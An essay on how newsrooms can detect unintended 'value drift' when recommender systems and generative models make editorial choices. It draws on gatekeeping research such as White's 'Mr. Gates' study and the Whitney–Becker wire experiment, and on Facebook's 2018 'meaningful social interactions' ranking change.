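# Detecting value drift when AI systems make editorial choices

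## Editorial judgment, its delegation to AI, and what counts as drift

Every news organization receives far more material than it can publish, so somebody has to decide which items run, where they appear on the page, how long they are and what the headlines say. These decisions make up editorial judgment, and until recently people made nearly all of them. Newsrooms and online platforms now delegate a growing share of them to two kinds of software. A recommender system scores and ranks items for a reader or a page. A generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. In news work, it finds sources, summarizes, rewrites and answers questions about events.

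The kinds of stories such software tends to select can change over weeks or months. After the model is retrained or its supplier updates it, stories about the courts or farming may appear less often, although no editor asked for fewer. A lasting change of this sort is value drift. It is easy to suspect but fairly hard to establish, because a front page also changes for ordinary reasons, such as when the courts go into recess, readers lose interest, or the editor-in-chief orders more business news.

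### Gates and gatekeepers

The usual vocabulary for news selection comes from research on food. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), the social psychologist Kurt Lewin reported interviews with 107 housewives in a midwestern American town about why their families ate what they ate. He reasoned that a family eats most of what reaches the table, so explaining its diet means explaining how food gets there. Food comes through channels, such as the shop, the garden or home canning, and each channel has several steps. It "does not move by its own impetus"; at each step, or gate, a gatekeeper lets it through or stops it. Forces push for and against an item at each gate, and a force can reverse once the item has passed. The price of a good piece of meat discourages a housewife from buying it, but after she has bought it, the price makes her careful that nobody wastes it. Similarly,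 the expense of a newspaper investigation makes editors reluctant to approve it, but once the money is spent, it pushes them to put the story on the front page.

Lewin thought the scheme also applied to news. In *Field Theory in Social Science*, a later collection of his papers, he mentions the path of a news item through a group and adds that either gatekeepers or "impartial rules" govern a gate. A former assistant, David Manning White, tried the idea on a newspaper's wire editor, as Thurman (2015) recounts in *Journalism, Gatekeeping, and Interactivity*. A ranking program resembles an impartial rule because it applies the same arithmetic to every story, but its impartiality is limited. Wallace (2017), in *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping*, points out that whoever runs an algorithm defines its sources and criteria, and that the algorithm cannot select anything it cannot read as data.

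Lewin also broke a gatekeeper's choice into parts that apply almost unchanged to software. To predict which food a housewife will choose, one has to know which values she applies (expense, health, taste, status), how heavily she weighs each one, and how each food rates on each value. Any of these can change separately. During the war, chicken went from a dish for company towards an everyday substitute for scarce meat. A family could have kept the same values at the same weights throughout and changed only how it rated chicken. Similarly, a newspaper's cuts to its court reports look the same on the page whether it cares less about public service or cares as much as before but no longer thinks of court reports as public service.

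An editor's taste explains only part of what gets published. Pamela Shoemaker and Stephen Reese, in their 1996 book *Mediating the Message*, sorted the influences on news into five levels, and Shoemaker and Vos later gave each level a chapter in *Gatekeeping Theory*. The teaching text *Hierarchy of Influences Model* illustrates the levels with newsroom examples. At the individual level, a reporter's politics may steer her to one angle of a story without her noticing. Routines are the repeated practices of the trade, such as giving both sides of a dispute an equal voice even when the evidence is lopsided. At the organizational level, a paper with a print-first identity will spend little on interactive graphics. Outside institutions also put pressure on the newsroom, as when an advertiser threatens to withdraw. The widest level is the social system, which includes the American habit of framing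 issues by their effect on private ownership and free markets.

The model ranks none of these levels above the others, but Thurman cites research in which routines outweighed journalists' personal characteristics. This finding is relevant to software because software works in a newsroom much as a routine does. A changed ranking rule automatically affects every page at every hour, while a new editor with odd tastes affects only the shifts that editor works.

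### How a recommender orders the news

The software first gathers a candidate pool. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version of this software that the social network X made public in 2023. It collected roughly 1,500 posts for each request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives a pool size of about 500 for social media. At a newspaper, the pool may be everything the paper published in the past two days, in which case whoever set that limit has already excluded older work, such as an investigation from last week.

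Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to click, like, repost or reply to each item, based largely on what similar users did with similar items. This forecast can be right or wrong, but somebody chose which reactions it covers. Those reactions don't include anything that leaves no trace in the data, such as whether a reader understood a verdict.

The third step combines each item's forecasts into one score. In its simplest form, this is a weighted sum, S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the predicted probability of a reaction and each w is the weight given to that reaction. The software then sorts the items by score, often applying a few final rules, such as one that prevents five stories in a row on the same subject.

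In 2023, X weighted a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. In August 2026 it published new weights, with a reply at 5.0. The table applies both reply weights to two invented stories and keeps the other two weights constant.

| Story | Reply | Repost | Like | Score at reply weight 13.5 | Score at reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | 2% | 1% | 10% | 0.330 | 0.160 |
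| Celebrity interview | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 0.268 | 0.225 |

The order reverses even though the stories and the forecasts stay the same. Li and Gao therefore call the prediction a forecasting task and the weighting a judgment by the platform. The simple ranker in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) gives a weight of 0.28 to how recent a post is and 0.15 to how often the user has liked or commented on the same author's work. Giving recency nearly twice as much weight is also a judgment, because no fact about the posts determines that ratio.

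Some designers make the values explicit. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set a weight for each of 19 human values, and the language model GPT-4o scores every post on each value. If "Tradition" has a weight of 1 and "Personal Security" a weight of 0.25, a post about security needs four times the score to rank equally with one about tradition. Lewin's weights and scales are both visible here, and changing either can change the ranking. If an engineer replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that gave the same posts lower scores for tradition, the feed would change even though every user's weights stayed the same.

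Such openness is uncommon. *Examining Algorithmic Gatekeeping Values via News Recommender Patents* (Bruns, 2025) summarizes a talk by Junbin Su, who found that fitting the news to the user played a larger part than the news values of the content in some 100 patents from China, the EU and the United States. Patents show what a company intended, and its running system may differ. *Where are the Values?* (Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 papers on news recommenders and counted 40 different values in them, but many of the papers tested their systems only for accuracy. A developer who measures only accuracy might not notice if a system stopped reflecting one of those other values.

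### How a generative model selects

A generative model's preferences come from a vast number of learned parameters, the instructions in each request, and the search tool that supplies its material. Because there is no short table of weights to read, an editor can learn about these preferences mainly by comparing the model's inputs with its outputs.

Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. They distinguished four layers of sources: those that exist, those a system can retrieve, those it presents, and those the journalist uses. Material drops out at each layer. A journalist in China could not get her AI tool to find anything in Arabic about a Middle Eastern foundation, or to reach WeChat Official Accounts, where many Chinese companies publish their announcements.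 The choice of languages and platforms is a value judgment about whose information counts, even if an engineer made it to reduce costs. The researchers also asked three systems an open question about a German investigation that was freely available online. Two failed to find the investigation's figures and the third gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly once the researchers supplied the web address, so the systems could read the source but had failed to retrieve it.

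After retrieval, the model keeps only some of the material. Yu and colleagues had models rewrite 12 articles for five audiences and checked each version for the two to four points a reader would need to understand the original. The versions kept about 75% of those points. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this share by only about five percentage points. The 75% is a rough figure because the sample is small and one researcher listed the essential points, with a journalist checking the list. The losses also differed by audience. When Gemini rewrote for intermediate language learners and for specialists, about a third of the points that survived in either version were missing from the other.

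The last editorial choice is wording. A producer at a public broadcaster gave the researchers the example of people who "opened their shops again" after some event. Saying instead that they "could open" them makes listeners begin to suspect that somebody had kept the shops shut. An attentive editor may catch that word because it is in the text. An omission isn't visible there, so an editor can verify every sentence of a summary and approve it without learning what is missing.

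### What counts as drift

Value drift is a lasting change in what a system favors, given the same pool and audience, that nobody responsible decided on. If a summarizer once reports an acquittal as a conviction, that is a single error that a correction can fix, not drift. A standing bias isn't drift either, because nothing changes. A recommender that has underplayed court reporting since its first day may do more harm than one that drifts, but comparing this month's choices with last month's won't reveal the bias. If the editor-in-chief orders fewer court stories, the change is policy rather than drift, even if the order is a bad one.

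The condition about deciding is the hardest to apply. X decided to cut its reply weight, so the change is policy for X, but a newspaper that depends on X for readers had no part in the decision. Similarly, a model maker decides on an update that a newsroom may not even hear about. It seems most sensible to ask whether whoever is responsible for the selection decided on the change. X is responsible for its feed, and the newspaper is responsible for the summaries it prints. Even then, someone can decide to change the code without deciding on its effects. If an engineer raises the weight on shares and this pushes court reports down the page, the engineer has decided only on the weight. The reports' lower placement is drift until somebody with the authority to accept it has reviewed it and done so.

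Editorial authority can sometimes pass to AI without anyone deciding to delegate it. In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 publications and other records, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) define editorial authority as the right to decide, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the result. They argue that this authority moves to language models inside newsrooms without any policy that grants it, because the models write fluently in the house style, deadlines are tight, and rewriting a machine's draft often takes more effort than starting afresh. Their argument is an interpretation of other people's research and doesn't measure how often this happens. An interview by Yu and colleagues shows how it can begin. An editor at a public broadcaster sometimes used her own AI assistant because the official tool lacked features she needed. If her assistant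 changed, her employer would have no record of it.

### Four reasons why a front page changes

Suppose a newspaper lets a recommender arrange its front page, and court reporting falls from 12% of the items there in March to 7% in September. With 30 items a day, or about 900 a month, chance alone would typically make two months differ by 1.4 percentage points, well below the five-point fall. The same fall between two single weeks of 210 items each would be weak evidence of drift, because chance would typically make them differ by nearly three points. Court stories also cluster around big trials, so chance can produce larger differences than these.

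If the fall is real, there are four explanations to separate, and each calls for its own records.

- The supply of news changed. One needs the share of court reporting in the candidate pool for both months. If it went from 10% to 5.8%, the selection ratio (share of the page divided by share of the pool) was 1.2 both times, and the recommender favored court reports as much as ever. If the pool stayed at 10%, the ratio fell from 1.2 to 0.7.
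- The audience changed. One needs to know who was reading in each month, and how often they opened a court story when the page showed them one in a comparable position. A wave of new subscribers who came for the football would shift the page with no change to the software.
- The system changed. One needs a dated log of every change to the model, the weights, the rules for the pool and the supplier's version, and ideally a frozen copy of the March system. Give the frozen copy September's pool and September's readers. If it still puts court reporting at 12%, the supply and the audience are not the immediate cause.
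- The organization changed its own standards. One needs the minutes, guidelines and instructions to engineers, with dates and names.

Strictly, only a change in the system that nobody decided on counts as drift. In a newsroom, though, the supply of stories, the audience and the system affect one another in a feedback loop. If the recommender shows fewer court stories, readers open fewer, and the next retraining lowers the forecasts for court stories again. The news desk sees the same click figures and sends fewer reporters to court, which leaves fewer court stories to recommend. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a loop with a formula that estimates what a recommender will push next month from what similar users reposted this month, with each account's share of those reposts raised to a power β. For a single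 user, with β set at 2, two accounts that split the reposts 60 to 40 get weights of 0.36 and 0.16, so a lead of 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25 to 1 without any change to the code.

A loop of this kind limits what the newspaper can learn from the frozen copy. If the March system, given September's pool and readers, puts court reporting at 8%, supply and audience account for most of the fall. But the recommender may have helped to shape both over the summer. To find out, the newspaper would need records from the months in between, showing what readers saw as well as what they clicked. It could also fill a few places on the page with randomly chosen stories to see how readers respond to court reports the recommender did not pick for them.

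### The baseline is a choice too

The right amount of court reporting is not necessarily 12%, since March may have had a notorious murder trial. Using an earlier period as the baseline means accepting the old page as the standard, along with any bias it had. A stated policy has more authority, but policies seldom name a percentage, and somebody has to turn "cover the courts properly" into a number. A panel of editors can judge case by case, but it has its own habits. The editor with the private assistant also remarked that journalists fall into routines, such as calling the same familiar experts, that do little for the range of views. Defining the category also requires judgment. If "court reporting" includes celebrity divorces, its share can stay at 12% while the criminal trials disappear. More elaborate measures, such as a divergence between the topic mixes of two months, depend on the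 same choices of baseline and category.

The baseline can also move. Yu and colleagues warn that as AI becomes part of everyday research, it may change the routines people would use to judge its effects. Editors who have worked from machine-made summaries for two years may find the 7% page normal. That is a good reason to write the standard down, with a date and a name on it, before introducing the software.

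## The wire editors: how an earlier filter shapes human choices

For much of the twentieth century, small American newspapers got their national and foreign news from agencies such as the Associated Press (AP), which sent dispatches by teleprinter all day. The agencies chose what to send, and a newspaper employee called the wire editor, or telegraph editor, chose what to print from it. Researchers studied these editors from the late 1940s to about 1980. Their findings matter to any newsroom where software sorts the news before a person makes the final selection, because that person can choose only from what the software lets through.

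### A box of rejected stories

*The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1950) describes a week in February 1949 when the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper kept every dispatch he rejected. White calls him Mr. Gates. He was in his forties, with about 25 years in journalism, and his paper sold about 30,000 copies in an industrial city of 100,000. He received copy from the AP, United Press and the International News Service. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the rejected dispatches and wrote on each one why he had turned it down, if he could remember. This took him up to two hours a night.

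The wire editor taught journalism part-time at Bradley University for White, the researcher, as Reese and Ballinger (2001) recount in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*. He may have chosen more carefully than usual in a week when he had to justify each story he rejected to a colleague.

White counted 423 notes that dismissed the event itself. Mr. Gates had written "B.S." on 18 dispatches and "Propaganda" on 16, and one note read "He's too Red." These remarks made the study famous, but they are a small part of the record. Another 910 notes concerned the choice among reports or the timing, and 640 of those were about lack of space. These notes grew more common as the evening went on, so a story good enough for the front page at half past seven could be rejected at eleven. The stories a wire editor printed therefore depended partly on the order in which they arrived.

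The notes are also less reliable than they look. One evening all three agencies sent a statement in which Samuel Stritch, an American cardinal, complained about their coverage of a trial. Mr. Gates rejected the AP version as propaganda. On the United Press version he wrote "No space—pure propaganda," and on the third only "Would pass." Someone who had only the last note wouldn't know that he considered the statement propaganda.

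### What the selection ratio adds

Over the week Mr. Gates received 11,910 column inches of copy, by White's table, and printed 1,297, or 11%. He cut human interest more heavily than the average category. It made up 35.0% of the copy he received and 23.2% of what he printed, a selection ratio of 0.66 (23.2 divided by 35.0). It still took up more of his pages than any other category, which fits his remark to White that he went for such stories "in a big way." Crime went from 4.4% to 3.2%, a ratio of 0.73. Farm news rose from 2.5% to 6.0%, a ratio of 2.4, and science from 1.7% to 4.9%, a ratio of 2.9. In inches, he printed 31% of the science copy and 7% of the human interest copy.

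White could work this out only because he had the box. The printed pages alone would have confirmed the editor's description of himself.

This doesn't mean that Mr. Gates liked science four times as much as human interest. The three agencies often covered the same event, and he normally needed only one version. The unused versions add to the "received" column and lower the ratio, most of all for a big running story. The biggest that week was the trial in Hungary of Cardinal József Mindszenty, which White counted as human interest. In the extreme case, if every human-interest story came in three versions and every science story in one, he would have received only about 1,390 inches of distinct human-interest copy and printed 22% of it, compared with 31% for science. The gap would shrink from more than four to one to about 1.4 to one. The science figure is also based on only 63 inches in seven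 issues, so one fewer 20-inch feature would have lowered the ratio to 2.0.

Even a reliable ratio doesn't show why Mr. Gates printed farm news. He may have enjoyed it, thought his readers needed it, or used it because the items were short and filled space at the bottom of a page. The notes help a little, and so does asking him, although people describe their own habits poorly.

The editor told White that he disliked "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome" and didn't help them a lot. But his dislike did not keep the trial of a Catholic cardinal out of his paper on February 9, when the agencies were filing the story heavily and newspapers across the country were giving it wide play. The trial took up about half of the paper's 44 inches of human interest news that day.

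### What the agencies had already decided

McCombs and Shaw (1976), in *Structuring the "Unseen Environment"*, used White's figures to rank the news categories by how much the agencies had sent and by how much Mr. Gates had used. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, report a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of .64 between the two orders, where 1 means that they match exactly and 0 that they are unrelated. For a restudy of the same editor 17 years later, the correlation was .80. Whitney and Becker describe seven categories, but all thirteen in the original tables give the same two correlations.

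These correlations are easy to overinterpret. An editor who chose dispatches at random would reproduce the agencies' order almost perfectly, so a correlation of .64 leaves a fair amount of room for Mr. Gates's own judgment. It is also compatible with his strongly favoring some categories over others. He gave science nearly three times its share of the incoming copy, but it rose only from thirteenth place to eighth because so little of it came in.

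Paul Snider repeated the study in October 1966, when Mr. Gates was 63 and still at the same desk. *På återbesök hos Mr. Gates* (Spetz, 1967), a digest for a Swedish government board, gives the figures for both years. The table shows seven of the categories, with ratios calculated from the percentages.

| Category | Received 1949 | Used 1949 | Ratio 1949 | Received 1966 | Used 1966 | Ratio 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
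| Human interest | 35.0% | 23.2% | 0.66 | 14.2% | 13.6% | 0.96 |
| Crime | 4.4% | 3.2% | 0.73 | 11.9% | 16.8% | 1.4 |
| National politics | 14.5% | 15.8% | 1.1 | 18.1% | 9.2% | 0.51 |
| International politics | 15.1% | 13.6% | 0.90 | 12.7% | 5.7% | 0.45 |
| War | 4.0% | 5.6% | 1.4 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 1.2 |
| Science | 1.7% | 4.9% | 2.9 | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.69 |
| Farm | 2.5% | 6.0% | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0 |

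Crime and science have changed places, and the editor seems half as interested in politics as before. Nearly everything around him had changed too, so what looks like value drift may have other causes. Snider attributed the rise in crime news to two trials that newspapers across the continent were covering at length. Disaster news also rose, because the paper had merged with its evening rival and the joint Saturday edition could not follow up Friday's evening stories. On that Friday, 35% of the incoming copy concerned storms in Texas, and Mr. Gates had to use it. The science ratio for 1966 represents about 17 inches of print.

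The possible range of the ratios had also changed. When only the AP supplied him, Mr. Gates received 1,971 inches in five days and printed 32% of them. An editor who prints 11% of the copy can reach a ratio of about 9 for a category by printing all of it. At 32% the ceiling is about 3, so the ratios will tend to be closer to 1 even if the editor's tastes are as strong as ever. Anyone who compares ratios before and after a change in the size of the pool should check the ceiling first.

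Mr. Gates gave Snider much the same answers he had given White, and thought he had succeeded in being neutral. No one could have learned from his own account that the pattern of his choices had changed.

Other newspapers followed the wire more closely than his. Whitney and Becker cite a study by David Gold and Jerry Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that took their state, national and foreign news from a single AP circuit. The papers' ranking of 13 categories agreed with the wire's at .915 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in Guido Stempel's study of six Michigan dailies, only eight of 764 individual wire stories ran in all six. Editors could therefore make their own choices, often disagree about stories, and still end up with roughly the agency's mix.

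Gieber (1956), in *Across the Desk*, studied this at 16 afternoon papers in Wisconsin that received only the AP wire. He asked each editor to keep a day's rejected copy with reasons, as White had done. He also had them choose from a mock file with no space limit, and compared what each paper printed with its editor's stated values. Together the papers used 51% of the AP's items, ranging from 37% to 69%, and their mix was a statistically good sample of the wire. The match is partly arithmetic, because an editor who prints half of the items cannot more than double any category's share.

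Habit also shaped much of what the editors printed. Most of them relied on the "budget," the AP's own list of the day's main stories. One paper often turned off its AP monitor at noon, two hours before press time, and its editor sometimes filled inside pages with copy in the order it had arrived. The composing room controlled the flow of copy in ten newsrooms. Eleven editors worked with punched tape that drove the typesetting machines, and ten of them said it made the job easier because they no longer had to check the AP's style. Four complained that the tape made their papers less individual. The editors called dispatches "junk" and "childish," but their opinions generally had no effect on what they printed. Most worked for papers with a rule against salacious crime stories, but such stories were printed anyway because nobody had time to stop them.

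Gieber called these editors passive, which is fair for most of them. But one sifted his copy carefully and used little more than a third of it. Another threw out stories about Democrats to suit his employer. Six more used headlines and placement to favor Republicans, so a paper could match the wire's proportions and still slant the news.

### Two decks of cards

This evidence is consistent with two explanations. The mix of stories the agencies send may shape the mix newspaper editors choose, or agency staff and editors may agree on how much crime or politics a page should carry because they learned the same trade. Telling these apart requires changing the agencies' mix while keeping the same editors.

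Whitney and Becker ran their experiment in May 1979 with 46 of the 52 people who chose wire news at newspapers and television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio. They made two decks of 98 cards, using items from old newspapers and wire copy and others they invented. Each card carried the opening paragraph of a supposed wire story. The balanced deck had 14 cards in each of seven categories. The unbalanced deck had roughly the proportions of the wire copy Snider had measured, from 5 labor stories to 24 international ones. Five journalism staff with editing experience scored every item for newsworthiness, and the researchers used the scores to make each category about equally newsworthy in both decks. Each editor then picked 21 stories from each deck, and about half the editors started with the balanced one.

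The researchers decided beforehand how they would interpret the results. If editors chose similar numbers of stories from every category of the balanced deck, they were following the wire. If they chose the usual proportions from the balanced deck, they were applying their own sense of the right mix, which they shared with the agencies. If they did neither, they probably followed the wire's mix when it looked normal and relied on individual taste when it didn't.

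| Category | Balanced deck: supplied | Balanced deck: chosen | Unbalanced deck: supplied | Unbalanced deck: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 14.3% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 14.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 14.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 14.3% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
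| International | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

In the unbalanced deck, the editors' choices followed the supply (r = .71). They did not recreate the usual proportions when choosing from the balanced deck. Their choices there correlated with the usual supply at −.41, which is too weak to mean much with seven categories. Their choices from the two decks were almost unrelated (r = −.05). Within the same half-hour, the same editors gave politics 22% of their choices when it was plentiful and 10% when it was not.

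Whitney and Becker conclude that newsrooms accept the wire's mix more or less uncritically. The result fits their third possibility better, since choices from the balanced deck were far from equal. The experiment also can't show that the editors were uncritical. An editor who weighed every story on its merits and never thought about categories would still pass on the wire's proportions, because a category with more stories has more good ones. The proportions get through either way, but the difference matters for the remedy, because telling such an editor to be more critical of each story would achieve nothing.

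The correlations also rest on only seven categories. International news was the main exception, making up a quarter of the unbalanced deck but only 13% of the choices from it. Without international news, the correlation for that deck would be .97. The editors chose less of it than its share of either deck, with ratios of 0.61 and 0.55 between its share of the choices and its share of the deck, so they evidently had at least one stable preference. Comparing these ratios across the two decks, rather than shares of the choices, gives a correlation of about .5, mostly because of international news. The −.05 therefore rules out fixed quotas, such as a fifth of the page for national news, but it doesn't show that the editors had no preferences. A single popular story could also distort the results. In the balanced deck, 38 of the 46 editors chose the same story, which accounted for 4% of all choices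 from that deck.

The decks were also artificial, which may have exaggerated the effect. They left out local news and the big stories of the moment. The editors had no pages to fill and no rival's front page to worry about, and no reader would see the outcome. The session, including a dozen interview questions, took about half an hour, which left less than ten seconds for each of the 196 cards. With so little time and nothing at stake, the editors may have gone along with the cards more readily than with real copy. The experiment is good evidence that supply substantially affects human choices, but the .71 figure doesn't show how large the effect is on a working night.

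### Correction by hints

Newsrooms could pull an editor back into line with few orders. For *Social Control in the Newsroom*, Breed (1955) interviewed some 120 newsmen, mostly in the northeastern United States. Every paper had a policy, meaning a fairly consistent slant on certain issues, carried out through omission, selection and placement. Nobody told new reporters what it was. Executives avoided openly ordering anyone to slant the news because that would have violated the trade's own ethics.

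The staff said they learned policy "by osmosis." They read their own paper every day, wrote stories like the ones they saw in it, and noticed what the editor struck out. One reporter wrote a series on hotels that discriminated against Jews. His boss called him in and didn't like it, and the series never ran. "You start to get the idea," the reporter said. Papers also influenced one another this way. In a companion article, Breed (1955) remarks that a newsman who is neither working nor chatting is probably reading a newspaper, and one of Gieber's editors took his cue from how the big morning papers displayed the news.

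The staff tended to go along with policy because they liked their colleagues and the work, respected older colleagues, hoped for promotion, and cared more about getting news than about arguing over it. Agreement alone doesn't explain this, since 42 of the 72 staff whose views Breed could compare with their paper's policy were more liberal than it. They also had little reason to fear for their jobs. One editor had fired two men in 12 years, and Breed came across a single demotion, of an acting wire editor who had failed to feature a story about a politician the paper protected.

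This kind of control keeps a paper close to its publisher's wishes, whether or not those wishes are good, and Breed worried that it kept readers from information they needed. It also depends on a superior who can see what has happened. Reporters on a regular beat, such as city hall, sometimes held back stories that would have served a policy they disliked, and no editor was on the beat to notice.

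White told Reese and Ballinger that he had once received such a correction himself. In the summer of 1947 he was working on the copy desk of the *Peoria Journal* and disliked the conservative columnist Westbrook Pegler. After some weeks the managing editor remarked that Pegler's columns were getting considerably shorter. White had been cutting sentences and whole paragraphs, perhaps without quite realizing it. He pointed to a jibe at the Catholic Church that he had cut from that day's column and said he was trying not to offend the readers. The editor accepted this and did not bring it up again all summer.

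The managing editor noticed the change because he knew roughly how long the columns had been. He didn't find the cause because White had a respectable reason ready and nobody looked at the earlier cuts. A box of those cuts would have shown whether they were all insults to Catholics.

Very little of Breed's system works on software, because gossip and the prospect of promotion don't affect a ranking program. If an editor moves a story up the page by hand, the program will rank the next one like it just as low, unless someone has set it up so that such corrections change its weights or instructions. Someone also has to state the policy, which publishers preferred not to do. A model trained on the paper's archive might learn part of the unwritten policy anyway, including parts the publisher would not want to defend in public.

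### When software stands at the first gate

Suppose that software sorts the incoming news and an editor chooses from what it forwards. Selection ratios multiply from one gate to the next. If court reports make up 10% of everything available but only 5% of the queue the software sends to the editor, the software's ratio is 0.5. The editor still selects court reports at the usual ratio of 1.2, so they make up 6% of the page. The combined ratio for the two gates is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Anyone who checks the editor's choices against the queue will find the usual 1.2 and conclude that nothing has changed. To bring court reports back up to 12% of the page, the editor would have to know that the software had reduced their share and then select them at a ratio of 2.4.

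Mr. Gates could look back at the copy he rejected, but an editor working behind a software filter never sees what it drops. Yu and colleagues observe that generative tools make exclusions harder to see than search engines do, because they also extract and combine the material. In one respect software is easier to check than a wire editor, because it can automatically save everything it rejects. A useful log would record every item in the candidate pool, when it arrived, whether the software forwarded it, which version was running, and what the editor did with it. A generative model can also attach a reason to each rejection, but Mr. Gates wrote three different notes on one cardinal's statement, which suggests that any such reason is a clue rather than an explanation.

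No published experiment seems to have given editors an AI-filtered feed, varied its mix of stories and measured whether their choices followed. *Robo-Reporters* (2026) criticizes research on AI journalism for evaluating systems in isolation. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* describes a field experiment that compared human curation with personalized recommendation. The editor engaged readers better when news was breaking or the software had little data on a user. The experiment did not test how an editor chooses from stories that an algorithm has already filtered.

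The nearest modern test used a signal attached to stories. Lamot and Van Aelst (2019), in *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, asked 136 political journalists in Belgium to arrange five headlines on a fictional homepage. Some saw readership figures in the style of Chartbeat, a real-time traffic tracker, with the figures for one headline either rising or falling. On a scale where 5 is the most prominent position, a headline about a television series averaged 2.52 with rising figures, 1.64 with no figures and 1.38 with falling ones. For a headline about youth unemployment, the figures made almost no difference. The effect also appeared among experienced journalists.

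Journalists stuck to their own judgment on the more serious story, which is encouraging. But they could see both the story and the number, so they could choose to ignore the number. If a filter removes the unemployment story before they see it, they can't make that choice. The experiment also used only one serious topic and one light one, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of news.

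A newsroom could run the missing test on its own tool. From one day's candidate pool, it would prepare two queues that differ only in how many court reports they contain. Each editor would choose a page from both queues, with half the editors starting with one queue and half with the other. If court reports rise from 5% to 10% of the queue and from 6% to 12% of the editors' choices, the editors are passing on the filter's proportions.

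## Facebook: a ranking change that altered what publishers produced

Facebook has far more influence over its suppliers than Mr. Gates had over his, since he could throw away nine-tenths of his copy without affecting what the agencies sent him the next day. Many publishers and political parties reach much of their audience through Facebook, so when it changes what it rewards, they change what they post. In 2018 it changed how it ranked the News Feed, each user's personalized stream of posts. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later disclosed internal documents in which staff discussed the consequences.

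Two years before that change, Facebook had automated a smaller editorial job. Its Trending module listed topics in the news, and a small team wrote a description of each, according to NDTV's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*. On Friday, August 26, 2016, the company dismissed the team and let an algorithm choose the topics, though people still screened them. Over the weekend, the module featured a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologized and said its editors had mistaken the story for a legitimate one, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder*. If so, the people screening the algorithm's choices failed to catch the error.

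Facebook's Trending module then featured a story from a 9/11 hoax site. Fortune (2016) reported that the Washington Post recorded Trending's topics and links every hour in the weeks after Facebook dismissed the editorial team, and found that the automated module was still featuring fake stories. Because the Post began recording only after the switch, it could catch errors but couldn't measure how far the selection had moved from the editors' earlier choices.

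### The points

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family over professionally produced content. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less publicized motive in Facebook's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and an employee mentioned both in an internal training video.

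The staff had just over a month to design the new metric. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes a December 2017 note that explains their method. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments.

In the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry," and a reshare without added text were each worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment with about five different words could qualify. An RSVP to an event earned 15 points in Metz's account and 30 in Hagey and Horwitz's. Facebook could then multiply the total according to how close the people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

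Facebook used these points to measure the News Feed's success, then arranged the feed to produce as many of them as possible. The table shows the points for two invented posts from a local newspaper.

| Interaction | Points each | Library opening: number | Library opening: points | Parking column: number | Parking column: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 300 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| "Love" or "angry" reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
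| Reshare without text | 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 4 | 120 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | | 334 | 570 | 140 | 1,210 |

If every interaction counted equally, the library would outscore the parking column by 334 to 140, though equal weighting was not Facebook's earlier formula and is used here only for comparison. Under the MSI points, the parking column scores more than twice as high as the library, and three-quarters of its score comes from comments. A thoughtful reply and an insult of the same length each earn 30 points. Jenna Burrell of the research organization Data & Society told Metz that the company's research seemed limited because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

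The closeness multiplier could have reduced the weight of such quarrels. If strangers wrote everything under the parking column, its score would fall to 363, below the library's 570. But if a reader reshared the column and friends argued about it, the friends' comments would presumably count for much more.

### How the staff noticed

Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought their feeds had become worse. That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed post about things "almost all white people" were guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by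 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook could test his claim.

In a November memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the posts that carried them drew more negative comments. The researcher examined 13 more publishers and domains and found the same pattern at other popular publishers. This is decent evidence that outrage brought publishers more clicks, but the researcher would have needed the same analysis for 2017 to show that the effect was stronger after the January change.

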